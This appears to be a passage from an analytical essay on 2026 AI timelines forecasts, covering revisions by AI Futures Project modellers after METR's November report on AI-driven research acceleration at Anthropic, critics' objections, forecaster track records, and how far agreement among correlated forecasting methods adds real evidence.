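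These two changes rest on different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check the shorter doubling time against METR's measurements, although part of that change came from METR's choice of new tasks. The lower requirement is a judgement about what one impressive model implies for a milestone nobody has reached.

The August update changed the model far more than it changed the forecast date. The modellers added uplift and revenue as methods. They also corrected an approximation that treated current progress as if AI contributed nothing to it, which would have made the Automated Coder arrive too early in the model. Lifland raised his estimates of how quickly AI's research taste improves after seeing a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* also stopped allowing for governments slowing AI down in its dates, so some of the forecasters were answering a different question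 than before.

Forecasters also revise their timelines without any news. A commenter on the forum version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* first placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then moved to slightly later dates after thinking more carefully. The commenter said their views weren't very stable on reflection.

### The November revision

The largest revision of 2026 followed METR's 5 November report on Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that its AI development, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was roughly twice as fast as in previous years. They would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

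In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The November estimate, which covers only the acceleration due to AI, is well ahead of the scenario's schedule. The August finding that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace averages many quantities over the whole period since April 2025, so the two don't necessarily conflict. But research uplift was the most delayed quantity in the February grading. That it went from far behind schedule to well ahead within nine months is a reason to doubt at least one of the estimates, though AI's contribution may also have grown quickly.

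The November update combines several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. This is a later milestone than the Automated Coder, so the dates aren't directly comparable with those in the earlier updates. Kokotajlo had previously given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. Both now expect it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

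| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
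| Keeping only the AI Futures Model's runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The last method keeps only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026, and takes their median date. If the modellers also require a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the median date moves later, because progress accelerates more slowly in the remaining simulations.

Filtering revises the forecast to fit the new observation, but it doesn't explain why that observation was so unlikely under the model. If the equations are wrong, the surviving runs are unusual results from the wrong model. The modellers tested several explanations, including different parameter values and changes to the equations, but reached no firm conclusion, so it is still unclear which of the two the model needs.

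The data are also hard to check. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with that position. He thinks more computing power for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. If so, progress could slow when spending slows.

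Tadepalli also objects to the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. The modellers give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. But METR studied only AI research, so its report gives people who already doubted the step to superintelligence no reason to change their minds. Progress in other fields may depend on data that an automated researcher can't quickly collect.

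The blogger Zvi has the opposite complaint in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that people should have revised earlier. He notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report. A forecaster who expects the next report to bring their dates forward should already have moved them. More exactly, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold after seeing the report, weighted by how likely each result is. A large revision is consistent with this rule if the result was a surprise, but forecasters who could have predicted METR's finding from what Anthropic had already published revised too late.

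### Other forecasters' records

Forecasts about benchmarks and revenue resolve much sooner than forecasts about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, examines a survey of predictions for 2025. Participants overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, expecting a score of 88% by the end of the year when the best result was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

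The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists, by contrast, underestimated benchmark scores. This is weak evidence that their median year for AGI, 2050 if it arrives this century, is too late. The institute's definition of AGI requires far more than high test scores, so a panellist could underestimate those scores and still be right about when AGI will arrive.

Median forecasts on Metaculus moved later during 2025–26, and the median for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026. A median can move somewhat later without any news. Suppose forecasters give AGI a 6% chance of arriving in the coming year, and it doesn't arrive. If they learn nothing else, their new median is the date by which they had previously given it a 53% chance, which is later than the old median. A larger movement requires new evidence, a change of mind or a change in who is forecasting.

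Between December 2025 and April 2026, the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates for the automation of coding about a year and a half earlier. Metaculus participants were forecasting a broader milestone with its own resolution criteria, so fast progress in coding could bring the AI Futures dates forward without much affecting the Metaculus forecast.

### How much agreement is worth

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues infer that agreement among different forecasting methods strengthens the signal. This is true if the methods make different mistakes, because averaging then cancels some of them out. If *n* methods have errors of similar size and the correlation between any two of those errors is *ρ*, then

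*equivalent number of independent methods = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

If the correlation between methods is 0.7, a plausible figure invented for illustration, three methods provide only as much information as 1.25 independent ones, and six provide only as much as 1.33. Nobody has measured the correlation for timelines forecasts, but several features suggest that it is high.

The methods often use the same data. Several compute-based models use Epoch AI's data, and METR's time horizons influence the AI Futures Model, survey respondents and prediction-market traders. Four of the five methods in the November table depend directly on evidence from inside Anthropic, and the first uses a recent trend that METR measured there. Their agreement on dates between February 2027 and mid-2028 does little to show whether that evidence is accurate or applies to other companies.

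The sources also share people and assumptions. Kwa based his simplified model on the AI Futures Model, and the AI Futures Project helped write the assessment of the 2025 survey. Zvi describes how several well-known forecasters moved towards earlier dates within days of METR's report. Those revisions all responded to the same report, so counting each as separate evidence would give it too much weight.

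The August update is a small test of RAND's inference, and in this case agreement between methods did not make the forecast robust to one new source of data. Kokotajlo had become slightly more confident because his three methods agreed on the Automated Coder, and the pace of *AI 2027* gave him a similar date. Within three months, METR's finding differed from what the model predicted, and he moved his forecast for the next milestone forward by more than a year.

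Agreement would mean more if it came from forecasters who used different evidence and expected different results. Naam's figures on completed work at OpenAI and Google are closer to independent evidence, since they don't depend on METR's tasks or Anthropic's staff. They point to later dates than the November update does. Both could be accurate if AI speeds up research mainly through short, easily checked tasks. In that case, a forecast that relies on AI taking over whole projects would still need evidence that AI will go on to handle longer tasks.
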